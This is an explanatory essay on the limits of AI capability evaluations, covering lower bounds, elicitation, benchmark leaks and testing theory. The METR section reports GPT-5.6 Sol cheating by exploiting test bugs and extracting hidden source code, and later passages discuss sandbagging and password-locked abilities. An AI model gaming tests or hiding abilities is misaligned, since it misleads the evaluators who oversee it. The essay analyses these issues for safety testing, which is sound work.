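# What AI capability evaluations can prove: lower bounds, and why they do not give upper bounds

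## What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do by giving it tasks under set conditions and grading the results. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these evaluations, often before a model's release. They look mainly for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make weapons or manipulating people. Several developers have written safety policies around capability thresholds, levels of capability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards, and they rely on evaluation results to decide whether a model has reached one.

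Completing a task in a capability evaluation shows that a model can do at least that much. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, a different tool or more time.

### One test from start to finish

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a typical case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published it in April 2026, just after the developer Anthropic announced the model. The task, which AISI named "The Last Ones", was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours.

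A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot attack anything without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scaffold from the original evaluation on this network as a standard loop in which the model reasons in writing, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats, with access to ordinary security-testing programs. The testers give the model its goal in the prompt and set an inference budget, the computation it may use on the task. AISI set this budget at 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The grader is the logic that scores an attempt, in this case by how far along the chain of steps the model got.

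Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole chain in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its progress was still rising when the budget ran out.

Ten attempts can yield quite different scores, depending on what the tester wants to know. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Suppose that the model's true success rate were the observed 30% and that attempts were independent. Then pass@3 would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, while pass^3 would be 0.3³, or under 3%. A company that wants a dependable assistant cares about pass^k. An attacker who can cheaply try again needs only one success, so for safety testing pass@k is usually the more telling number. (Ten attempts pin down the 30% only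 loosely: a standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%.)

All of these figures describe the performance of the whole arrangement, not the model alone. A single model name can also cover several checkpoints (saved versions), which may perform differently. In May 2026 AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

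*HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in particle physics, splits the test setup into six factors, including the task, the model, the scaffold, the tools and the provider through which testers access the model. The provider is easy to overlook, but two companies that advertise the same model may add different standing instructions or handle long inputs differently.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analyses over 18,000 runs on scientific tasks and attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to noise between runs of the same configuration. Among the factors varied in the main experiments, the information given to the agent had the largest effect, larger than the choice of model or the budget. A bigger budget could lower the score when the agent had too little information to use it well. The runs cover only four tasks in two fields, so this ranking may not hold everywhere.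 According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score, so the overall score can hide a change on the particular task an evaluator is worried about. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a scaffold that is too restrictive can also cap the result.

The grader and the test environment also belong on the list. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure. The environment affected the results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports tests on a harder simulated network with stronger security controls. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest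 cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for the test, and a set-up error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended. The scores apply to models tested under those conditions, and AISI cautions that they do not describe the public versions, which have safeguards on.

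### From a score to a capability

People nevertheless read such scores as facts about the model. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this reading is an inference, and that it presupposes a theory of what being capable means. The simplest theory comes from the testing of people. Classical test theory treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The theory assumes that the error averages out to zero and is unrelated to ability. For example, a candidate might misread one question and guess another correctly by luck. If the assumption holds, the average score over many sittings approaches θ. Nearly all published AI benchmark scores are averages of this sort, so they presuppose the theory.

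Jo and Wilson think that current AI systems break its central assumption. A model's results shift systematically with the phrasing of the question, the settings and the surrounding context. For each test item i they therefore write:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s is the shift from the phrasing xᵢ, r is the shift from the settings h (such as how much randomness goes into choosing each next token), and g is the shift from the context c (such as standing instructions to the model). The dots stand for influences nobody has listed yet. Ten attempts, or even ten thousand, under one prompt and one group of settings average away only ε. The other terms stay in the score at full size, and the score alone doesn't show how large they are.

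The choice of theory also changes what a result means. Jo and Wilson ran seven open models on eight tasks and estimated their abilities in several ways. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks. Item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of each question, gave it a lower ability on the task with easier questions, though both results are correct by their own definitions.

Jo and Wilson accept that rough benchmarks are a legitimate way for developers to compare this week's version of a model with last week's. But they argue that developers who use one without a theory of capability still make assumptions about which variation is noise, and that problems arise when someone reuses the score for another purpose, such as a claim about safety. They propose that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score means, which sources of variation the test averaged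 over, and which it held fixed.

For safety testing, capability is what a model can do on a kind of task when it is used well, within a stated budget of effort. This is closer to a maximum than to an average. In their worked examples, Jo and Wilson define ability as performance averaged over natural phrasings of a question, but an attacker has no reason to stick to natural phrasings and will keep whichever one works. If S(m, c) is the success rate of model m in configuration c, then the model's capability is the largest value of S(m, c) over all configurations that fit the budget, but testers observe only one or a few of those configurations.

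### Floors and ceilings

Elicitation is everything testers do to get a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, more computation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a chosen kind of task). The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got and what they would get with the best available method. A lower bound, or floor, is a level of capability the model has been shown to reach, while an upper bound, or ceiling, is a level it has been shown not to exceed.

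A high jumper who clears 1.80 metres can jump at least 1.80 metres. If she then knocks the bar off at 1.90, that is a null result, meaning that the ability being tested did not appear. She might still clear 1.90 with a better run-up, another technique or a season's training. Physiologists know enough about muscle and gravity to rule out four metres without a test, but that upper limit is far above 1.90 and does not come from her failed jumps.

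Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its proposal for safety testing on this distinction, with one family of tests for whether a model could cause extreme harm and another for whether it would be inclined to. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack the simulated network, so the three successes are evidence that it can, but not evidence about whether it would attack anything unasked. Propensity can still distort a capability measurement through sandbagging, when a model scores below its ability on a test for strategic reasons.

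Shevlane and colleagues also gave an early warning, under the name "capability overhang", that models sometimes have capabilities the research community has not noticed. Their example is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had been available for many months before researchers demonstrated that it did significantly better when prompted to write out intermediate steps of reasoning. Anyone who had tested it with plain prompts before then would have reported a lower capability in good faith.

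In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (November 2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that when a system completes a task, testers know for certain that it can do at least that much. How far the ability carries over to other contexts is unclear. A system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real-world problems don't come from that set. Testers mostly work with proxy tasks, which stand in for real activities that are too dangerous, slow or costly to test directly. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a system may show considerably more ability in real conditions than it did on the proxy. Proxy tasks can also overstate ability. AISI points out that The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty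 for setting off alarms, so a real network could be harder.

They argue that safety protections must cover at least the capability that tests have demonstrated. Because that capability is only a lower bound, protections must exceed it by some safety margin, and nobody can be certain how wide the margin should be. In their view, tests cannot provide an upper bound because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited the best a model can do. They limit this conclusion to the current paradigm, in which testers infer capability from observed behaviour.

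AISI words its own findings in much the same way. In April it called Mythos Preview "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access to them. When the model failed on Cooling Tower, AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office part of the network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as writing that the December results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling".

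### What people could get out of a model, and what it could do alone

Safety testers might want either of two upper bounds, and the claim that tests provide no upper bound has to be considered separately for each. For misuse, the relevant bound is the most that people could get the model to do, because an ability that nobody can elicit does not help a criminal. Testers therefore need to find at least as much as any attacker would, but not everything the model can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that testers might be able to justify claiming they have done this if they have more access than attackers. Testers would get versions of the model without safety training and would be allowed to fine-tune them, while the public would get only monitored access.

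Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle set an upper bound on misuse by particular attackers with particular means, but they do not believe that current tests do so. Testers lose their advantage over attackers if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because attackers can then fine-tune it too. Testers also cannot easily judge what a state's intelligence service could get a model to do, since that information is secret.

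If the worry is an AI system that pursues harmful ends on its own, the upper bound has to be the most that the system itself could do, and the comparison with human attackers no longer helps. Testers must get close to what Barnett and Thiergart call the "true limit" of the model's capabilities. The system might use abilities that no tester has discovered. It might also reach a dangerous result by a route that no human would take. That route may not require the skills that the proxy tasks test, so failure on those tasks offers little reassurance. The system might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Unlike a criminal, who wants the model to do its best, a misaligned system (one whose aims conflict with those of its developers) could have a reason to look weak.

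AISI's December test does not give an upper bound on what the models can do, either alone or with a human. The models worked without human help on a goal the testers had set, so the result is a lower bound for autonomous work under instruction. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI also expects that a human steering the agent, a better scaffold or a bigger budget could each improve the results.

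Barnett and Thiergart suggest that elicitation may become easier because future systems, trained directly on long independent tasks, may depend less on scaffolds and special tools. An ordinary test would then come closer to measuring what a system can do. They call this prediction very uncertain. Such training would do little about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

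## What a success establishes

Barnett and Thiergart's rule is that completing a task proves a model has at least the ability the task requires. This holds only if the model actually completed the task. A model can pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, or because its training data contained the answer. Passing one run out of ten also supports a weaker claim than passing all ten.

### Passing without doing the task

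In June 2026 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same runs. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their times become the measure of difficulty. The model then makes six independent runs at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

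P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because P(h) = 1/2, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, and not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions, and these revealed information about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depends heavily on what the testers do with such runs:

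| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which can make the estimate too low, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. The estimate can also be too high if reviewers missed some of the cheating. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The last figure is far beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

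The strict treatment is still right for a lower bound, because extracting an answer from hidden source code is no evidence that the model could have written the program itself. It is evidence that the model can find holes in the software around a test, which would be relevant in a cybersecurity evaluation. The 11.3-hour figure is a best estimate that could as easily be too high as too low, so the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, is a safer lower bound.

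Even the 5-hour figure depends on how well the reviewers caught cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. It also believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Slightly different instructions might have given the same model a different horizon.

METR had no reliable time-horizon estimate, so it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

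### Leaked answers and faulty graders

A model can also pass a test because it has seen the answer before, even if the run shows no sign of cheating. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Each comes from an issue in an open-source Python project. The model gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see.

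OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the audit that led the company to stop publishing scores on the set. OpenAI had become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter anyway and correctly placed it around version 4.1 of the software, the version whose release notes describe it.

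OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different developers about every problem in the set, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they could reproduce. All three produced the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash output details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's ID.

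A pass on a leaked problem shows that the model can supply a fix it may have seen. It is weak evidence that the model can repair an unfamiliar fault of similar difficulty, which is how readers usually interpret the score. A model that can recite a fix when questioned might still have worked it out during the test, but OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen. OpenAI does not say how much this raises scores, so there is no simple way to correct old ones.

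The same audit found errors in the opposite direction. OpenAI selected 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct program that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one original fix dealt with three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

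These faults hide successes, so the lower bound is lower than it could be, but still valid. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. If the other 418 are sound, a model that did exactly what the descriptions asked, and never guessed an unstated requirement, would score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. A score well above 84% would have been a reason to suspect leaked answers.

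Grading errors threaten a lower bound when they let bad work pass. OpenAI's audit could reveal little about how often this happens, because it examined problems that a model tended to fail. METR has more direct evidence from follow-up work, which found that AI agents score substantially lower when their work is graded as a whole instead of by automatic tests. So a pass from an automatic grader is firm evidence that the code passes those tests, but less firm evidence that a careful colleague would accept it.

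Newer problems help for a while. In February OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that leaks were much rarer in it and that no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI has since audited the set in a similar way.

### One success and a reliable success

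If a model completes a task without a leak and the grader is sound, how much the success establishes depends on how often the model can repeat it. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on The Last Ones, the simulated network that AISI used in April, in three of ten attempts.

A single success would have shown that the model's success rate in that set-up is above zero. Guessing is unlikely to explain a completed 32-step attack, though it could easily explain a correct answer to a multiple-choice question with four options. We need statistics to estimate how far above zero the rate is.

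Assume that the n attempts are independent and that each has the same chance p of success. The probability of k or more successes is then

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%. If the true rate were any lower, a result as good as the observed one would turn up less than one time in twenty. For three successes in ten attempts, the equation becomes

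1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05

and its solution is p ≈ 0.087. The observed rate of 30% therefore supports a claim of at least 8.7%, at 95% confidence. (The interval of 7% to 65% given earlier is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A lower bound only has to guard against overstating the rate, so the one-sided limit puts the whole 5% at the bottom.)

If every attempt succeeds, the equation reduces to pⁿ = 0.05, and the lower limit is 0.05^(1/n). A few cases show how slowly confidence builds up:

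| Result | Observed rate | One-sided 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April) | 30% | 8.7% |
| 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint, The Last Ones, May) | 60% | 30% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy) | 100% | 78% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99% |

The May result, which the news site The Decoder reported, more than triples the lower limit, while the observed rate doubles. The last row shows why evaluators almost never claim very high reliability for a long task. METR gives related reasons for not publishing a 99% time horizon. The estimate would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

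These limits apply to one model in one set-up, and they assume that the testers fixed the number of attempts in advance. Testers who keep going until something works need a different formula. Similarly, if someone tries a model on twenty tasks and publishes only the most impressive result, the lower limit for that task is no longer a 95% limit, because the best of twenty results is more likely to be lucky.

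In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes the time horizon on grounds of reliability. He praises the care that went into METR's tasks but thinks the measure built on them rests on a flawed premise. The measure expresses a problem's difficulty as the time a human expert needs, and rates a model by the length of the problems it gets 50% correct. Marcus is especially critical of people who extrapolate from the resulting graph to claim that AI will soon do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive work.

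The 50% bar is indeed low for that use of the graph. An employer who wants to hand over a job needs to know what the model does dependably, which can be much less than what it does half the time. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. On the curve above, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), so these figures imply a β of about 0.58. With a slope this shallow, success falls gradually over a wide range of task lengths, so a single number describes the curve poorly.

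A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so a model can succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. However, six successes in six runs only show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate on a task is above 61%.

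For rare, severe harms, a 50% threshold can be too high because an attacker cares about pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. A safety assessment that required 50% reliability would have set this result aside in April. Yet even at the lower limit of 8.7%, ten independent attempts would give a 60% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At the observed rate of 30%, the chance would be 97%.

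But this argument holds only if the attacker can tolerate failed attempts and recognise a successful one. On a defended network, one failed attempt might raise an alarm that ends the operation. A person who breaks into a network knows it at once, but someone who gets ten sets of laboratory instructions from a model, one of them correct, may have no safe way of finding out which. In that case, the model's reliability matters a great deal.

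### When the test runs out of hard tasks

To measure how far an ability extends, a test needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls this bracketing. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's collection, which left few tasks hard enough to bracket its ability from above. Its estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

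The shallow slope increases the effect of noise on the horizon estimate. If a model with the same β as Opus 4.5 succeeds on 50% of tasks that take a person five hours, its horizon is five hours. If it succeeds on 60% of them, the curve puts its horizon at ten hours. Testers could tell 50% from 60% with many long tasks, but long tasks are expensive to build and to try out on people.

METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more and only five take 16 hours or more. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it put the horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. There are almost no results above that point to fit the curve to, so an estimate of 30 or 100 hours would depend mostly on the curve's assumed shape and on a handful of tasks that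 might happen to suit the model.

METR's shortage of harder tasks does not weaken the lower bound that Mythos Preview's successes establish, but it does make models harder to compare. If two models both score "at least 16 hours", the chart cannot show whether the second is slightly or vastly better than the first. Lee makes the same point about the apparent acceleration in early 2026, which might have been real or a statistical artefact.

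METR's contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day, so METR thinks its task times are probably longer than an expert would need. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger collection, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of the much older GPT-4. A horizon is therefore a lower bound for work like the tasks in the collection, as measured by the people who tried them.

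AISI had the same difficulty with its simulated networks. In April it expected that networks without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra then had an unbroken run of successes on Zero Energy, a hardened network, so even that network can now give only a lower bound on the strongest model's capability.

METR's more recent reports rely less on one number. An August copy of its chart has no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. These omissions alone are weak evidence of a change, because METR says it can't test every release and publishes only figures it is confident in. On METR's list of model reports, the next entry after GPT-5.6 Sol is Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

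For that evaluation, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not aim to test whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Results on long, difficult tasks are relevant to both of METR's questions, but a success on one task is only indirect evidence of a faster research programme.

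On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

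It also includes work that no automatic test can grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human judges are harder to exploit than hidden tests, but they are slower and can disagree, so establishing each success on this kind of task takes far more work.

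## What a failure establishes

GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, the hardened network on which GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run. It failed with the prompts, scaffold and budget that the testers chose, which does not prove that it would fail with others.

### One method and every method

The claim that a model can do a task means that some method within budget B gets the model to do it. A method specifies everything about how the model is elicited, including the number of attempts, and B limits the resources the method may use. A single working method proves the claim, however many others have failed.

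Saying that a model cannot do a task within budget B means that no method within that budget, including those nobody has thought of yet, gets the model to do it. If testers try twenty methods and all of them fail, they have proved this only if no other method is possible within the budget.

The same holds for success rates. Write K(m, B) for the model's capability within budget B, which is the largest success rate S(m, c) over all methods c that fit. Testers try only some of these methods, say c₁ to cₖ. The best of a few methods can't beat the best of all of them, so

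max S(m, cᵢ) ≤ K(m, B)

Suppose that testers try four methods on a model and get success rates of 0%, 5%, 20% and 30%. The model's capability is then at least 30%. A fifth method might work 60% of the time, which would double this lower bound, or it might never work and leave the bound unchanged. The testers can't tell from the first four results which to expect. To establish an upper bound, they need an argument that covers the methods they haven't tried.

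### Why the budget has to be stated

A ceiling on a model's capability is meaningful only for a given budget of attempts and training. A program that picks letters at random will eventually type any ten-letter password if it may try all 141 trillion combinations, but nobody would call that an ability to guess passwords. Similarly, with enough examples and computation, almost any model could learn almost any task, in the extreme case by memorising answers that the trainers put into the training data. If training were unlimited, every model would have nearly the same capability, and we could no longer use capability to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

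Training also raises the question of whether the model that succeeds is still the one under test. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, points out that fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so anyone who identifies the model with its weights has a different agent afterwards. Evaluators don't need to settle this if they state a budget B and claim that someone who starts from this model and spends at most B can produce a system that does the task. For misuse, what matters is whether someone can do this.

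A useful budget has several parts: the tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, the hours of skilled work on prompts and scaffolds, and the data and computation for training. Its size depends on whom the testers are worried about. A criminal with a few thousand dollars and a state intelligence service have different budgets, so the same model has a different ceiling for each. K can only stay level or rise as B grows, because every method that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. (Some agents do worse when they are made to use more tokens, but a person with a large budget is free to spend only part of it.)

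### The same argument in philosophy and computing

The asymmetry is much older than AI testing. The philosopher Karl Popper objected to a rival account of science because it counted statements like "unicorns exist" as scientific. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no one can definitively show that such a statement is false. Failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

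The discussion page *karl popper summoning demons* quotes another of Popper's examples, the theory that some finite sequence of Latin couplets, pronounced in the right manner at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. Popper grants that this theory is verifiable in principle, since somebody might find the couplets. But it is untestable, because no list of failed couplets can refute it. The claim "Some prompt makes this model design a working weapon" has the same form, though for most models it is much more plausible.

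On Popper's account, the claim that no method within B works is a respectable scientific conjecture, as long as people try hard to refute it and nobody mistakes its survival for proof. Like "all swans are white", it cannot be conclusively verified, but a single counterexample refutes it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends this attitude for computer security, proposing that claims evolve in response to counterexamples. An AI developer could do the same by publishing a claim of inability together with its budget, inviting outsiders to refute it, and narrowing it whenever one of them succeeds.

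A stated budget does make the claim finite, at least for prompts, because only so many prompts of a given length exist, and testers could in principle try them all. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considered this kind of exhaustive testing for hardware that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Checking all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. There are far more possible prompts than that. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens.

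Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. In a capability evaluation, a prompt that works corresponds to the bug, so failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that a function with a small enough set of inputs can be checked completely. Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the program as a black box and reason from its internal structure. Programmers can do this because people designed that structure to be understood, but nobody designed the internal structure of a trained language model that way. A later section covers attempts to reason from a model's internals, along with other arguments for inability.

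The same asymmetry exists in computer security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure. He also proves that the claim that an event will occur can be verified but never falsified unless someone specifies a time interval. For example, no number of years without a correct guess refutes the claim that an attacker will eventually guess a six-character password. Similarly, no number of failed tests refutes the claim that a model could do a task with enough effort, unless someone specifies a budget for that effort.

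Herley, however, is mainly concerned with the opposite mistake. If no observation can show that a system is secure, none can show that a precaution was unnecessary either. Precautions then accumulate, because new attacks are reasons to add them and no evidence can justify removing them. Herley mentions that he used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. AI safety could end up in the same position. If a model's failures on capability tests were no evidence that it lacked a capability, no test result could justify dropping a safeguard, and developers would have to treat weak models like strong ones. It therefore matters what a series of failures can rule out.

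### Exceptions where nobody looked

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) studies when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. For example, testers who have checked only some pairs of numbers might want to claim that a model adds every pair correctly. The testers see the model's answers but not its internals.

For claims of this all-embracing kind, the main result is negative. Wu and colleagues prove it for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that take in n bits and put out a single bit. The output is 1 if the system makes an error on that input and 0 if it doesn't. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the testers want to estimate the total number of errors to within M. They may ask T questions. The theorem holds for sufficiently large n and for circuits above a modest size. If

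T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4

then no testing strategy can promise an estimate that good, with a probability of at least two thirds, for every circuit of that size. Strategies that choose each question in the light of earlier answers are no better.

The proof arranges the 2ⁿ inputs in a row and chooses a circuit at random. With probability one half, the circuit makes no errors. Otherwise, it is wrong on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 neighbouring inputs. Until the testers see an error, they learn nothing about where to look next, so the chance that any of their T questions lands in the block is at most T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, or one quarter. If no question lands there, every answer is correct whether or not the block exists. The number of errors is then either 0 or 2M + 1, and no single estimate is within M of both. The testers therefore fail at least three eighths of the time, more than the one third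 the theorem allows.

So for a task with 64-bit inputs, such as adding two 32-bit numbers, a billion tests would miss a block of four billion wrong answers at least three times out of four. A simple circuit can produce such a block, because it only needs to compare each input with two stored numbers. But the errors affect only about one in every 4.6 billion inputs, so they would barely change an average score. The theorem therefore threatens claims about every case much more than claims about the typical case.

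The theorem is about certifying correctness, so applying it to inability is an inference from the theorem and not part of it. Suppose an output of 1 now means that an input gets the model to do something dangerous. The same counting argument applies, so testers who have seen only failures cannot tell a model that always fails from one that succeeds on a narrow block of inputs. This inference has two weak points. First, Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks, including the transformers behind today's language models, but they have not proved this. Second, the theorem covers the worst case. It shows that some small circuits would fool the testers, but not whether real models ever have abilities that appear only on such narrow blocks of inputs. Someone could deliberately create such a model, for instance by training it to show an ability only after a secret password.

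Testers can conclude more from a few tests if they know how the possible behaviors are structured. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether an odd number of bits in some chosen group are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If testers know that a circuit computes some parity function, but not whether it is the right one, a wrong one would pass ten random tests only once in 1,024 times. Similarly, if we knew that a model able to exploit one kind of software flaw could exploit most related kinds, failures on a few kinds would be evidence that it couldn't exploit the others. But whether these abilities go together is an empirical question about models, and testers can't answer it from the failures alone.

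Wu and colleagues also have a positive result, for claims about averages. They call a source of tasks with fixed probabilities an environment, and they ask how many tests it takes to estimate a model's average performance in m environments at once. If the environments have nothing in common, testers have to examine each one separately, so the number of tests grows at least in proportion to m. If the environments overlap, testers can draw tasks from one common pool. They then weight each result by how much more often that task occurs in a given environment than in the pool. For an error of at most ε in every environment, with probability 1 − δ, the number of tests they need is of the order of

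(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where V measures how poorly the best common pool covers the environments. With δ at 5% and V held fixed, going from 10 environments to 1,000 less than doubles the number of tests, whereas with separate testing it would rise at least a hundredfold. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model's internals. It does require testers to know the environments in advance, and it covers average performance, so it offers little protection against an attacker who picks the one unusual input that works.

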